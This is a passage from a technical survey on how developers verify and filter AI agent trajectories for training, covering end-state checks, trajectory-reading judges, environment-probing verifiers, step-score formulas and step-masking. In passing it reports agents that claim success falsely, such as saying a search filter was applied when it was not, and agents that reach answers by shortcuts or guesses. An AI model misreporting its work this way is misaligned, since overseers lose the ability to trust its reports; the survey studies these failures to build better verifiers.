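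The two rules can keep very different sets of attempts. Suppose the starter code reaches 80% accuracy and four attempts reach 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%. With a threshold of 0.1, the z-score rule keeps the last two, although both made the program worse, and the baseline rule keeps none. If the attempts instead reach 82%, 84%, 86% and 88%, the baseline rule keeps all four and the z-score rule again keeps two. In practice, on 195 of the 555 tasks, GPT-5 never beat the starter code. The baseline rule excludes those tasks from training, while the z-score rule can still use any that have valid scores.

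Cai and colleagues report that the baseline rule produced the best agents, followed by the z-score rule and then no filter. Results on individual tasks were less clear, with the baseline rule best or tied for best on 8 of 13 evaluation tasks and no filter best or tied on 3. Among z-score thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, 0.1 worked best. They present this as support for strict filtering, but by their own definition 0.1 is the most permissive of the three. If scores followed a normal distribution, it would keep about 46% of attempts, compared with 31% for 0.5 and 16% for 1.0. The result therefore better supports looser filtering.

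Researchers also need to check that the agent earned its numeric scores. In the comparison of filters, the agent trained under the baseline rule scored 100% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two standard image-classification tasks. Ordinary classifiers make some errors on both, so leaked test labels or a faulty scoring program are more likely explanations than a perfect classifier. If the same thing happened while the training data was being collected, both rules would have favored the affected attempts, because they would have had the highest scores.

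## APIGen-MT and VAGEN: judging tool traces by the state they leave behind

Most agent work outside software repair has no ready-made tests. An airline's customer service agent changes database records, for example, and a desktop agent changes files and settings. Developers can still check these changes automatically if they have worked out the correct end state in advance.

### Tasks with a known end state

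*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) produced training data this way for τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. The agent has 15 functions that only read the database and 13 that change it.

APIGen-MT first creates a blueprint for each task, containing an instruction for the customer, the function calls that fulfil it, and any information the agent must give in reply. A language model drafts the blueprint from a sample of functions, company rules and customer records. A program then runs the calls and records how they change the database. It also runs Python tests based on the company rules to catch combinations such as returning and cancelling the same order. Finally, several language models vote on whether the recorded changes fulfil the instruction. A blueprint that fails goes back to the drafting model with a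 summary of its faults. With this feedback, 70% of the tasks passed, compared with 28% without it.

The vote is probably the weakest step. The program checks that the calls run and obey the rules, but only the vote checks that they match the customer's request. If the vote approves a blueprint with a mistake in it, an agent that follows the instruction correctly will fail, and one that makes the same mistake will pass.

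The team then had GPT-4o play the agent and another language model play the customer. The customer model was given the instruction but not the functions, and it revealed the details over several turns. Because it could drift from its instruction or give in to the agent, the team sampled four drafts of each customer message and had the model critique them and choose one. GPT-4o had up to three attempts at each task.

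Let $\Delta(\tau)$ be the total change that trajectory $\tau$ makes to the database, $\Delta^*$ the change that the blueprint's calls make, and $o^*$ the required information. The acceptance rule is

$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}\big[\Delta(\tau) = \Delta^*\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the agent's replies match } o^*\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. About 67% of the simulated conversations passed. They contained seven function calls on average.

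### One booking, three conversations

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday, add a checked bag and tell her the total cost. The blueprint's calls change the flight and add the bag, and the required information is the total cost, "$40".

| Conversation | Calls the agent makes | Final reply | Database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking, changes the flight, adds the bag | "Both changes are done, for $40." | Correct | Accept |
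| 2 | Looks up the booking, adds the bag, compares three flights, changes the flight | "That comes to $40 in total." | Correct | Accept |
| 3 | Looks up the booking, changes the flight | "You're on Thursday's flight with one checked bag, for $40." | No bag | Reject |

A verifier that compared the calls with the blueprint's list would wrongly reject the second conversation, and one that read only the final reply would wrongly accept the third. Comparing end states gives the correct verdict on both. The verifier also needs to check the reply, because an agent could make both changes correctly and then quote the wrong price.

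This rule can still pass an agent that breaks the airline's policy. If agents must confirm a caller's identity before changing a booking, one that skips the confirmation leaves the database in the same state and passes. The Python tests would not catch this, because they run on the blueprint's calls and not on the sampled conversation. The rule can also reject good work. If two Thursday flights would suit the passenger and the blueprint lists only one, an agent that books the other fails.

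### What the trained models scored

Prabhakar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the accepted conversations, with the standard loss mask. They added function-calling data from other sources. The table gives success rates on τ-bench in percent.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 24.4 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| xLAM-2 32B (fine-tuned) | 64.3 | 45.0 | 54.6 |
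| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 50.4 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| xLAM-2 70B (fine-tuned) | 67.1 | 45.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o (the teacher) | 62.8 | 43.0 | 52.9 |

Both fine-tuned models scored slightly higher than the teacher. Filtering could explain this, since the students imitated only GPT-4o's successes. But the students had also practised on these two services, because the training tasks use the same functions and company rules as the benchmark. The size of the lead also depends on the simulated customer. When the team switched the retail test to the steadier customer used for data collection, GPT-4o rose to 67.0% and the 70-billion-parameter model to 68.8%, cutting the lead from 4.3 points to 1.8.

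The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a better test of general skill because it uses other functions. The largest model scored 75.1% on its multi-turn tasks, compared with 41.0% for GPT-4o. It's unclear how much the filter contributed, because the main experiments include no model trained on unfiltered conversations. The third of the conversations that failed went unused, although methods that relabel failed traces might have recovered good steps from them.

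### Judges that only read the trajectory

End-state checks take work to write, and a developer can't inspect the database behind a live website. Many projects therefore rely on a judge that reads the trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares expert labels for 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks with the verdicts of twelve judges and the results of the benchmarks' own rules.

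*Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepts. The last two columns show the measured rates applied to a sample with 300 successful attempts.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Successes kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 168 | 32 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 249 | 108 |
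| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 269 | 150 |

No judge reached 70% precision. Lù and colleagues consider precision the more important measure for rejection fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate every failure that the filter keeps, while a rejected success only makes the training set smaller. The rules are more precise than the judges, but their rejections aren't random. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence. Training on what such rules accept would favor agents that answer in the expected format. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o as an agent on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

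The judges often made mistakes because they relied on the agent's account. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge counted this as a purchase. In another, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were even worse at identifying unwanted side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

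Newer models make the same kind of error. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 human-labelled trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers. The judges accepted failed attempts that the agent had declared complete far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a subset of 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and average accuracy was 52%. These figures overstate the error on ordinary attempts, because the human annotators had also disagreed on most of the hard cases.

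A failing verdict can also have causes other than the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates real agent failures from correct work that the checker rejected and from broken tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled the same 150 trajectories and disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74 of them.

Organizing how a judge reads a trajectory seems to help. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write the scoring criteria from the task alone, before any model read the trajectory, so that the agent's behavior could not influence them. Their verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't request. They report that it accepted between 1% and 8% of failed attempts, while two older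 judges accepted far more: at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's. They credit the design, but their verifier also runs on a newer model than the other two usually do.

The verifier gives two labels. The outcome label records whether the user got what they asked for. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, and it doesn't penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password gets full process points and a failed outcome. A filter on outcomes would discard that trajectory even though the agent did nothing wrong.

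### A verifier that inspects the environment

Reading a trajectory more carefully doesn't help a judge when the evidence isn't there. In one test, a user asked an agent to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked at the switch, but the panel closed and no later screenshot showed the switch. The agent reported success, but a judge couldn't tell from the trajectory whether the mode was on.

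The example comes from Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, who built a verifier called VAGEN that can operate the computer after the agent has finished. A language model first condenses the agent's record into a list of what appeared on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans and reasoning. The verifier then works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

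1. It reads the list and looks at the final screenshot.
2. It opens earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. It inspects the machine itself by running shell commands or Python code, or by clicking through the interface.

In the "Do Not Disturb" case, VAGEN reopened the notification panel, found the switch off, ran shell commands to confirm this and marked the attempt as a failure.

Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other verifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. All the verifiers ran on the same model, and human reviewers corrected the benchmark's labels.

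| Verifier | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | Action history and last 15 screenshots | 87.7% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| ProRe | Mostly its own probes of the environment | 90.0% | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| VAGEN | Trajectory first, then probes if needed | 94.0% | 95.2% | 92.9% |

VAGEN was 8.2 points more accurate than FullTrajEval, the best judge that only read the trace. At these rates, VAGEN accepted about 14 failed attempts and FullTrajEval about 30. Most of the gain seems to come from access to the machine. When the team removed VAGEN's inspection tools, its accuracy against the benchmark's uncorrected labels fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to FullTrajEval's 78.1%. Removing only the shell and Python tools lowered accuracy by about one point, so operating the interface was more useful than those tools.

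The reviewers found no false passes among the attempts that the benchmark's own test scripts had accepted, but they agreed that the scripts had rejected 34 successful ones. One script rejected a photo named "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of allowed names included "Mount Hua.jpg" but not that variant. The reviewers' counts imply that the scripts had perfect precision, a recall of about 86% and an accuracy of about 91%. VAGEN is therefore only slightly more accurate than the scripts, and it accepts more failed attempts. It is mainly useful for tasks that have no scripts, and a developer filtering training data should still use scripts where they exist.

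The team also used VAGEN's verdicts as the reward for training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating interfaces, with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks. The model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with rewards from VAGEN, and to 30.5% with rewards from ProRe.

For candidate selection, Cui and colleagues derive how far a pass-or-fail verifier can raise the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the verifier judges successes and failures correctly with the same probability $a$, and the system submits a random attempt from those accepted. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the verifier's precision,

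$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $a = 0.9$ the limit is 69%, and with $a = 0.8$ it is 50%. Only a better verifier or a better agent can raise this limit. The formula assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. In practice, pass@k is also an upper limit.

Inspection also requires the environment as the agent left it, so the verifier must run before anyone resets the machine and must not alter the evidence. Cui and colleagues recommend a sandbox and a read-only mode. Stored trajectories can't be checked this way without a live environment. The same limit applies to verifiers that explore a code repository before scoring a patch.

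### When a model simulates the environment too

In APIGen-MT a language model plays the customer, but the functions run on a real database. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used a language model to simulate the functions and the database as well. In their system, TRUSTEE, one 8-billion-parameter model writes the task, plays the user, makes up plausible tool responses from the tools' names and descriptions, and grades the result. The grade is 1 if the attempt meets all the criteria, 0 if it meets most, and −1 if it meets few or contains a severe error. The agent trains on these grades with GRPO.

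Tang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't need to be accurate. Even if a simulated weather service returns invented weather, an agent can learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and report what comes back. They also point out that the grader has the user's full goal and the tools the task should require, which the agent lacks. A small model can therefore provide a useful signal when grading an agent of equal ability.

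A good grade means that the model that wrote the tools' responses also judged the conversation consistent with the goal. It doesn't show that a real service would have accepted the calls or that anything changed. In the booking example, the model could confirm a seat on a full flight and then count that confirmation as proof when it grades the conversation. The two errors are likely to occur together because the same model makes both. The model also has the user's goal when it writes the tools' responses, which could make the simulated tools more cooperative than real ones.

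Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from tests outside the simulation. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 0% to 7.9%, about thirteen times that of the next-best method. The score is still low, but the gain shows that the grades were accurate enough on average to teach some tool use.

### Adding up step scores

A *process reward model* scores each step of an attempt rather than the attempt as a whole. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one for science questions that agents answer with web searches and Python code. They labeled any training step with a failed tool call as bad. From each remaining step, they completed the attempt several times and labeled the step as good if enough of the completions reached the known correct answer. A language model also checked the choice and use of tools.

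To choose among several attempts at a question $q$, they add up the step scores and subtract a penalty for length:

$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(q, z_{\le t}) - \lambda T.$$

Here $f$ is the score, between 0 and 1, of step $t$ given everything up to and including it, $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ is the penalty per step. Without the penalty, the sum favors long attempts. Five steps at 0.8 add up to 4.0, less than the 6.0 from ten steps at 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 1.5 and 1.0, so the shorter attempt scores higher.

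The penalty doesn't remove the bias, because the formula is the same as adding up $f - \lambda$ over the steps. Any step that scores above $\lambda$ still raises the total, so twenty steps at 0.6 would reach 2.0 and rank first again. If $\lambda$ is higher than most step scores, the bias reverses to favor attempts that stop early. Averaging the scores would avoid both problems.

Summing or averaging step scores gives too little weight to a single fatal mistake. An attempt with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0 totals 8.1, which beats the 8.0 from ten steps at 0.8. The length penalty doesn't change the ranking because both attempts have ten steps. If the step that scored 0 booked the wrong flight, the formula selects the attempt that left the wrong state.

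Using Sci-PRM to select answers brought modest gains. On ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.1% alone, 64.7% when it took the most common of eight answers, and 66.2% when Sci-PRM chose the answer. Sci-PRM's step scores were less reliable on steps where the agent acts on its environment by calling a tool. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 on steps without a tool call and 0.56 on steps with one.

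## Iris: filtering web search trajectories by answer and then by turn

A web search agent usually leaves only an answer to check, rather than a patch or database state, so most developers filter its trajectories by comparing that answer with a stored one. This comparison is easy, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the search was sound. *Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes two search agents from September 2026, adds a second filter that examines individual turns.

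### Questions and teacher trajectories

To write each training question, a language model starts with a web page about the intended answer, follows its links, and extracts a graph of the people, places and works it finds. It then writes a question that takes several steps through the graph to answer, and replaces each name in the question with a description. For example, a film title might become "a desert epic from the early 1960s". The agent has to work out what each description refers to because it has no names to search for.

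Liu and colleagues kept a question only if a reference model failed to answer it from memory but succeeded when given the graph. The first condition removes questions that need no search, and the second removes many with a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. They also added questions from public and in-house collections.

A teacher model then attempted the questions on the live web, using one tool to search and another to read pages. A model summarized each page, and the teacher received only the summary. This keeps trajectories short, but a verifier that reads the trajectory also gets only the summary and can't check it against the page.

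### The coarse filter

The coarse filter keeps a whole trajectory only if it meets three conditions. The trajectory must end properly with an answer that a judge considers equivalent to the reference. The agent must not repeat itself, call tools uncontrollably or leave a block of reasoning unfinished. The trajectory must also contain a minimum number of turns with tool calls, which removes cases that a direct lookup could resolve.

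The main test for repetition measures how well the text compresses. For each window $w$ of the text, the filter computes

$$\rho(w) = \frac{|w|}{|\mathrm{zlib}(w)|},$$

the window's length divided by its length after compression with the standard program zlib. A few thousand characters of English prose shrink to about half their length, for a ratio near 2. One sentence repeated over the same length gives a ratio of several dozen. The filter discards the trajectory if any window reaches a set threshold. Simpler rules look for repeated lines and for consecutive tool calls with identical arguments.

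### The fine filter

A correct trajectory can still contain a redundant search, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or reasoning that doesn't match the action after it. In the fine filter, a judge labels each of the model's turns KEEP or MASK, given the question, the reference answer and a fixed number of neighboring turns. Masked turns stay in the context but don't count in the loss, like the badly formatted turns that Golubev and colleagues masked.

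To derive the judge's criteria from the data, Liu and colleagues had the judge criticize a sample of trajectories freely, collected the faults that recurred, such as misreading the question, and wrote them into the judge's instructions. They also limited masking to 10% of the model's turns in any trajectory, because a search that looks wasteful by itself may be legitimate exploration. If ten turns in a 40-turn trajectory are bad, the judge can mask at most four, and at least six still count in training.

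The judge is given the reference answer, so it may label a reasonable search for another candidate as wasteful. It may also miss a contradiction with a page the agent read much earlier, because its input includes only nearby turns. Like the labelling model that Slinko and colleagues used to mask steps in failed software-repair trajectories, it may miss many bad turns.

### Four trajectories for one question

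An agent can reach the correct answer in ways a developer wouldn't want it to learn. It may have known the answer beforehand, guessed it, found it through a shortcut, such as a quiz page that gives the solution, or cited a page that doesn't support it. Guesses can make up a large part of the accepted data. Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 20 find the answer properly and 30 narrow it down to three candidates and pick one at random. On average, ten of those guesses are right, so guesses make up a third of the accepted trajectories.

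Here is an invented question: "A ship's doctor described a new orchid in the 1890s. In which town was the illustrator of that description born?" The reference answer is Marlow. The agent has to identify the doctor, then the illustrator, then the birthplace. The table assumes a minimum of five tool-calling turns, with one call per turn.

| Trajectory | What the agent does | Answer | Result in Iris |
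|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds all three facts in 14 calls but repeats one search | Marlow | Accepted, with the repeated search masked |
| B | Finds the doctor in two calls, then answers from memory | Marlow | Rejected by the coarse filter as too short |
| C | Finds the illustrator in 12 calls, then cites a biography that gives no birthplace | Marlow | Accepted, perhaps with the last turn masked |
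| D | Finds the doctor, then spends 12 calls on another illustrator with the same surname | Henley | Rejected by the coarse filter as wrong |

A filter that checked only the answer would keep A, B and C. The length rule removes B, but it would keep a trajectory in which the agent had memorized the answer and made ten needless searches before giving it. The earlier test of the questions is the main protection against this, but it is incomplete because the teacher may have memorized facts that the reference model hasn't.

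C is harder to handle. If the biography is within the judge's window, the judge can mask the unsupported claim and leave the sound searches in the training data. But if the agent had copied the answer from a quiz page early on and then read irrelevant pages, the 10% limit would let the judge mask only one of the 13 turns. Rejecting D also has a drawback, because the training data loses the searches that correctly identified the doctor.

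Answer matching also fails when the reference answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues found such an error in BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 Chinese search questions, in a question about the second marriage of a *Game of Thrones* character. The reference answer is "Lannister", the family of her first husband, so an agent that correctly answered "Bolton" received no credit. In training data, such a mistake does the same harm as a faulty blueprint in APIGen-MT.

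One remedy is to reward the evidence as well as the answer. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a judge calculates what share of a list of evidence requirements each trajectory meets. Only trajectories with a correct answer receive an additional reward based on that share. In the orchid example, A would receive more than C.

### Results without an ablation

The full training procedure alternates supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. After each round of reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues selected questions that the agent had answered correctly at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, they kept the shortest successful trajectory that met a required minimum number of turns with tool calls. If the successes took 6, 14 and 22 such turns and the minimum was 10, they would keep the one with 14. They used these trajectories in the next round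 of fine-tuning.

The table gives the final scores in percent. A reset clears the agent's history and restarts the question when the context fills up before the agent has answered. Iris-mini has 35 billion parameters and Iris-pro has 397 billion.

| Benchmark | Iris-mini, no resets | Iris-mini, resets | Iris-pro, no resets | Iris-pro, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 64.7 | 82.2 | 72.6 | 88.6 |
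| BrowseComp-ZH | 72.3 | 84.8 | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| DeepSearchQA (complete answers) | 81.0 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 92.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.2 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 56.4 |

With resets, Iris-pro scores about the same on BrowseComp as Claude Fable 5, which the team lists at 88.0%, and slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. Resets alone add 17.5 points to Iris-mini's score, more than its 3.4-point lead over the next-best agent of its size, so comparisons between search agents mean little unless both handle a full context the same way.

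None of this shows how much either filter contributed. Liu and colleagues don't report how many trajectories they sampled or kept, how the models scored after supervised training alone, or what happened without the fine filter.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a different task, in which agents learn to train other language models. Filtering their trajectories only by behavior led to an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for filtering only by outcome. The outcome filter improved results in slightly more settings (8 of 12, compared with 7), but in two settings its agent never completed a successful training run. Checking how an agent works can therefore matter as much as checking its result. However, the experiment filtered whole trajectories, so the value of masking individual turns remains untested.

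### Exact matches, shortcut checks and quality checks

*WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler filter, sampling several trajectories per question and keeping those whose final answer exactly matched the reference. Taken literally, this rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently, as the "Acadia National Park" rule did. It would accept both B and C, though the team tried to prevent cases like B by discarding questions that a model could answer without tools.

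In *VSearcher*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also applied most of their checks to the questions, each of which includes an image. They removed questions that a weaker model could answer directly or from the text alone. They then filtered Gemini 3 Pro's trajectories only by whether the answer was correct, which left 1,308 trajectories.

In *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a second model to look for shortcuts in trajectories for their InfoSeek questions, but only in the second of two training rounds. In the first round, Qwen2.5-72B made two attempts at each of 55,000 questions, and about 24,000 attempts, or 22%, were correct. The team kept correct trajectories with shortcuts because they thought a small model would benefit from varied solutions early in training. In the second round, sampling from their partly trained 3-billion-parameter model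 yielded 16,494 trajectories. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter these down to 3,450 that contained several searches and more careful reasoning.

The final model answered 16.5% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of web pages. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether the shortcuts had helped in the first round. Both rounds ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded any correct answer in the right format, so an agent could earn the full reward by taking the kind of shortcut that the filter had removed.

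Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, applied four checks and were left with 33,000 trajectories. They removed trajectories with failed tool calls, then those with formatting errors, then those with wrong answers. Finally, a judge read the remaining trajectories and rejected those in which it found any of six faults, including invented search results, false claims that a tool had returned something useful, and beliefs kept despite contrary evidence. An appendix adds a rule excluding trajectories under 8,192 or over 131,072 tokens.

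OffSeeker's last check should reject C entirely, whereas Iris would mask at most one of C's turns. OffSeeker's check would also discard a long, mostly sound search because of one logical error. Rejecting whole trajectories makes sense when a developer can sample as many as needed, but masking makes more sense when correct trajectories are scarce.

### OffSeeker's preference stage

After fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the accepted trajectories, Zhou and colleagues had it make several attempts at each task. An evaluator model scored the attempts for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The team paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones and dropped tied pairs. For example, scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5 give three pairs: 9 over 8, 9 over 5, and 8 over 5. They then trained the model with DPO on about 21,000 pairs, treating each trajectory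 as one long answer rather than using a multi-step form of the loss.

Because the pairs come from graded scores, a task can still contribute pairs when every attempt failed. But the evaluator may score a wrong answer higher because its explanation is convincing.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this offline training can replace online reinforcement learning, in which the model searches the live web while it trains. Their results include scores for WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained online.

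| Benchmark | OffSeeker after fine-tuning | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all six scores, which suggests a small but real effect. The 3.9-point gain on GAIA amounts to four more correct answers out of 103. OffSeeker beats WebExplorer-8B on three benchmarks and loses on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp, whose questions require the most searching.

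Agents trained offline can therefore match some agents trained online, but they're well behind the best of them. Reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, while DPO added 2.4 points to OffSeeker's score. Online training doesn't always help, though. DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1% on the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues gave their own 8-billion-parameter model only 50 steps of online training, mainly to measure the cost, so they didn't fully compare the two methods on one model.

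The cost advantage of offline updates also shrinks once data collection is counted. The 50 online steps cost about $350 in search fees. The offline updates had no search fees, but the team had to collect the trajectories on the live web. At an average of 11.2 tool calls per task, 33,000 trajectories would take about 370,000 calls. If every call were a search, that would cost about $370 at the team's price of $1 per 1,000 searches, not counting rejected attempts or the preference stage. Other teams save more because they can reuse the published data.

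### Choosing among finished searches

At run time there is no reference answer, but a developer can run several searches and compare their results. Majority voting submits the answer that the most trajectories reached. It works well when correct searches agree and wrong ones reach different answers. In *DeepDive* (2025), voting raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on 266 BrowseComp questions from 12.0% to 18.8%. Choosing the answer from the trajectory with the fewest tool calls scored even higher.

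That result is compatible with the minimum length in Iris. Among attempts at the same question, a long trajectory is often a search that went wrong, but across questions, a short trajectory often means that the question was easy.

A judge that reads the evidence can select an answer that most trajectories did not give. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes two ways to use the judge's scores. One is to submit the answer with the highest single score. The other is to add up the scores of all trajectories that share an answer and submit the answer with the highest total. Suppose three trajectories answer "Marlow" with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and one answers "Henley" with 0.8. The first method selects Henley. The second selects Marlow, with a total of 1.0 against 0.8, as a majority vote would.

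The better choice depends on why the three trajectories agree. Their agreement is good evidence if they found separate sources, but it adds very little if they all relied on the same mistaken page. *TRACE* (2026) uses this kind of information by building a graph that links trajectories through the documents they share. It then scores each trajectory with evidence from the others and submits one of the existing answers.

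Qiao and colleagues instead had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, read the final reports of parallel searches and write a new answer. This raised their agent's score on BrowseComp from 37.3% to 51.7%. The larger model scored only 2.3% when it searched by itself, so most of the gain probably came from combining the reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, adding searches beyond eight helped less. The team doesn't compare this method with voting. A model that writes a new answer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

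Better selection could still improve results a lot. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), pass@k kept rising with more attempts, but the agents couldn't reliably identify the correct ones. The experiments tested voting, pairwise comparison and GPT-5 as an outside judge. Answers to some questions can't be checked at all. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) gives the example of predicting future events, where no source can yet confirm an answer.

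### Reports without a single correct answer

Research agents also write long reports, for which there is no reference answer to match and no identical answers to count. Evaluators often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular task; rubrics can rank software patches too. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, a judge decides whether a report meets each criterion $r$. With $y_r$ equal to 1 if it does and 0 if not, and $w_r$ for the importance that human annotators assigned to the criterion, the score is

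$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

A report that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 5 scores 0.5.

Specific criteria make the judge's task easier. *DEER* (2025) explains that broad criteria leave the judge to decide what to look for, which makes scores inconsistent. It adds that the judge may lack the expertise to notice errors or omissions, so its experts list what each report should contain. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) provides more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for just over 100 tasks, or about 25 per task.

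How closely such judges agree with people depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which presents a report-writing system called DualGraph, five annotators reviewed a judge's verdicts on 254 criteria across ten reports. All five considered the verdict reasonable for 225 criteria (88.6%). But they saw the judge's score and explanation first, and people may accept a score they would not have chosen on their own.

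*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) used a harder test, in which experts ranked three reports for each of 120 queries. The judge's rankings matched theirs 61.11% of the time. This equals 220 of the 360 reports, so the figure probably counts the reports that the judge and the experts ranked the same. If so, random guessing would score one-third. The team had also adjusted the judge's prompts to match expert scores on 120 reports, so agreement could be lower on new topics.

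Human graders also often disagree with each other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) cites 68.44% agreement between annotators for DeepResearch Bench, the benchmark that DualGraph's annotators also used. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show whether a judge is as reliable as a person. The ranking result is the most relevant to rejection fine-tuning, because a developer who keeps only the judge's top-ranked report for each query will often train on one that experts ranked lower.

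## Step Rejection Fine-Tuning: learning from trajectories that failed

Rejection fine-tuning discards the most data on hard tasks, where a model has the most to learn. It left out 92% of the recorded attempts in SWE-Gym, and about 61% of the 25,000 trajectories released with SWE-smith also failed. Many steps in these failed attempts were sound. For example, an agent may find the right file and reproduce the bug, then write a patch that misses one case. The filter discards those useful steps along with the patch.

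Training on every trajectory would recover those steps, but the model would also learn to imitate the mistakes. In April 2026, Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains Research proposed step rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the failed trajectories and leaves only their bad steps out of the loss.

### The critic and the mask

A critic, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt, identifies the bad steps. It reads a trajectory without being told whether the patch passed. It is prompted to work out the shortest correct path to a fix, then compare each step with that path. A step is "good" if it is necessary for that path, "unnecessary" if it neither helps nor harms, and "harmful" if it leads away from the path, such as a wrong edit. Labelling 5,000 failed trajectories cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

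Only harmful steps in failed attempts are masked. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains all the trajectories, passing and failing, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SRFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T_\tau} w_t \, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a masked step and 1 for any other. As with the formatting errors that Golubev and colleagues masked, the bad steps stay in the history $h_t$, so the model can learn to undo a bad edit without learning to make it. The mask doesn't make the mistake less likely, as a preference update could.

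### A failed repair in six steps

Suppose an agent is fixing the leap-day bug, and one hidden test checks that the parser still rejects 29 February 1900, which is invalid because 1900 was not a leap year. The last three columns show whether each method trains the model to imitate the step.

| Step | What the agent does | Critic's label | Whole rejection | Unfiltered training | Step rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
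| 1 | Finds and opens the parser | Good | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Runs a script that reproduces the error | Good | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Edits the function that prints dates | Harmful | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Reruns the script, sees the same error and undoes the edit | Good | No | Yes | Yes |
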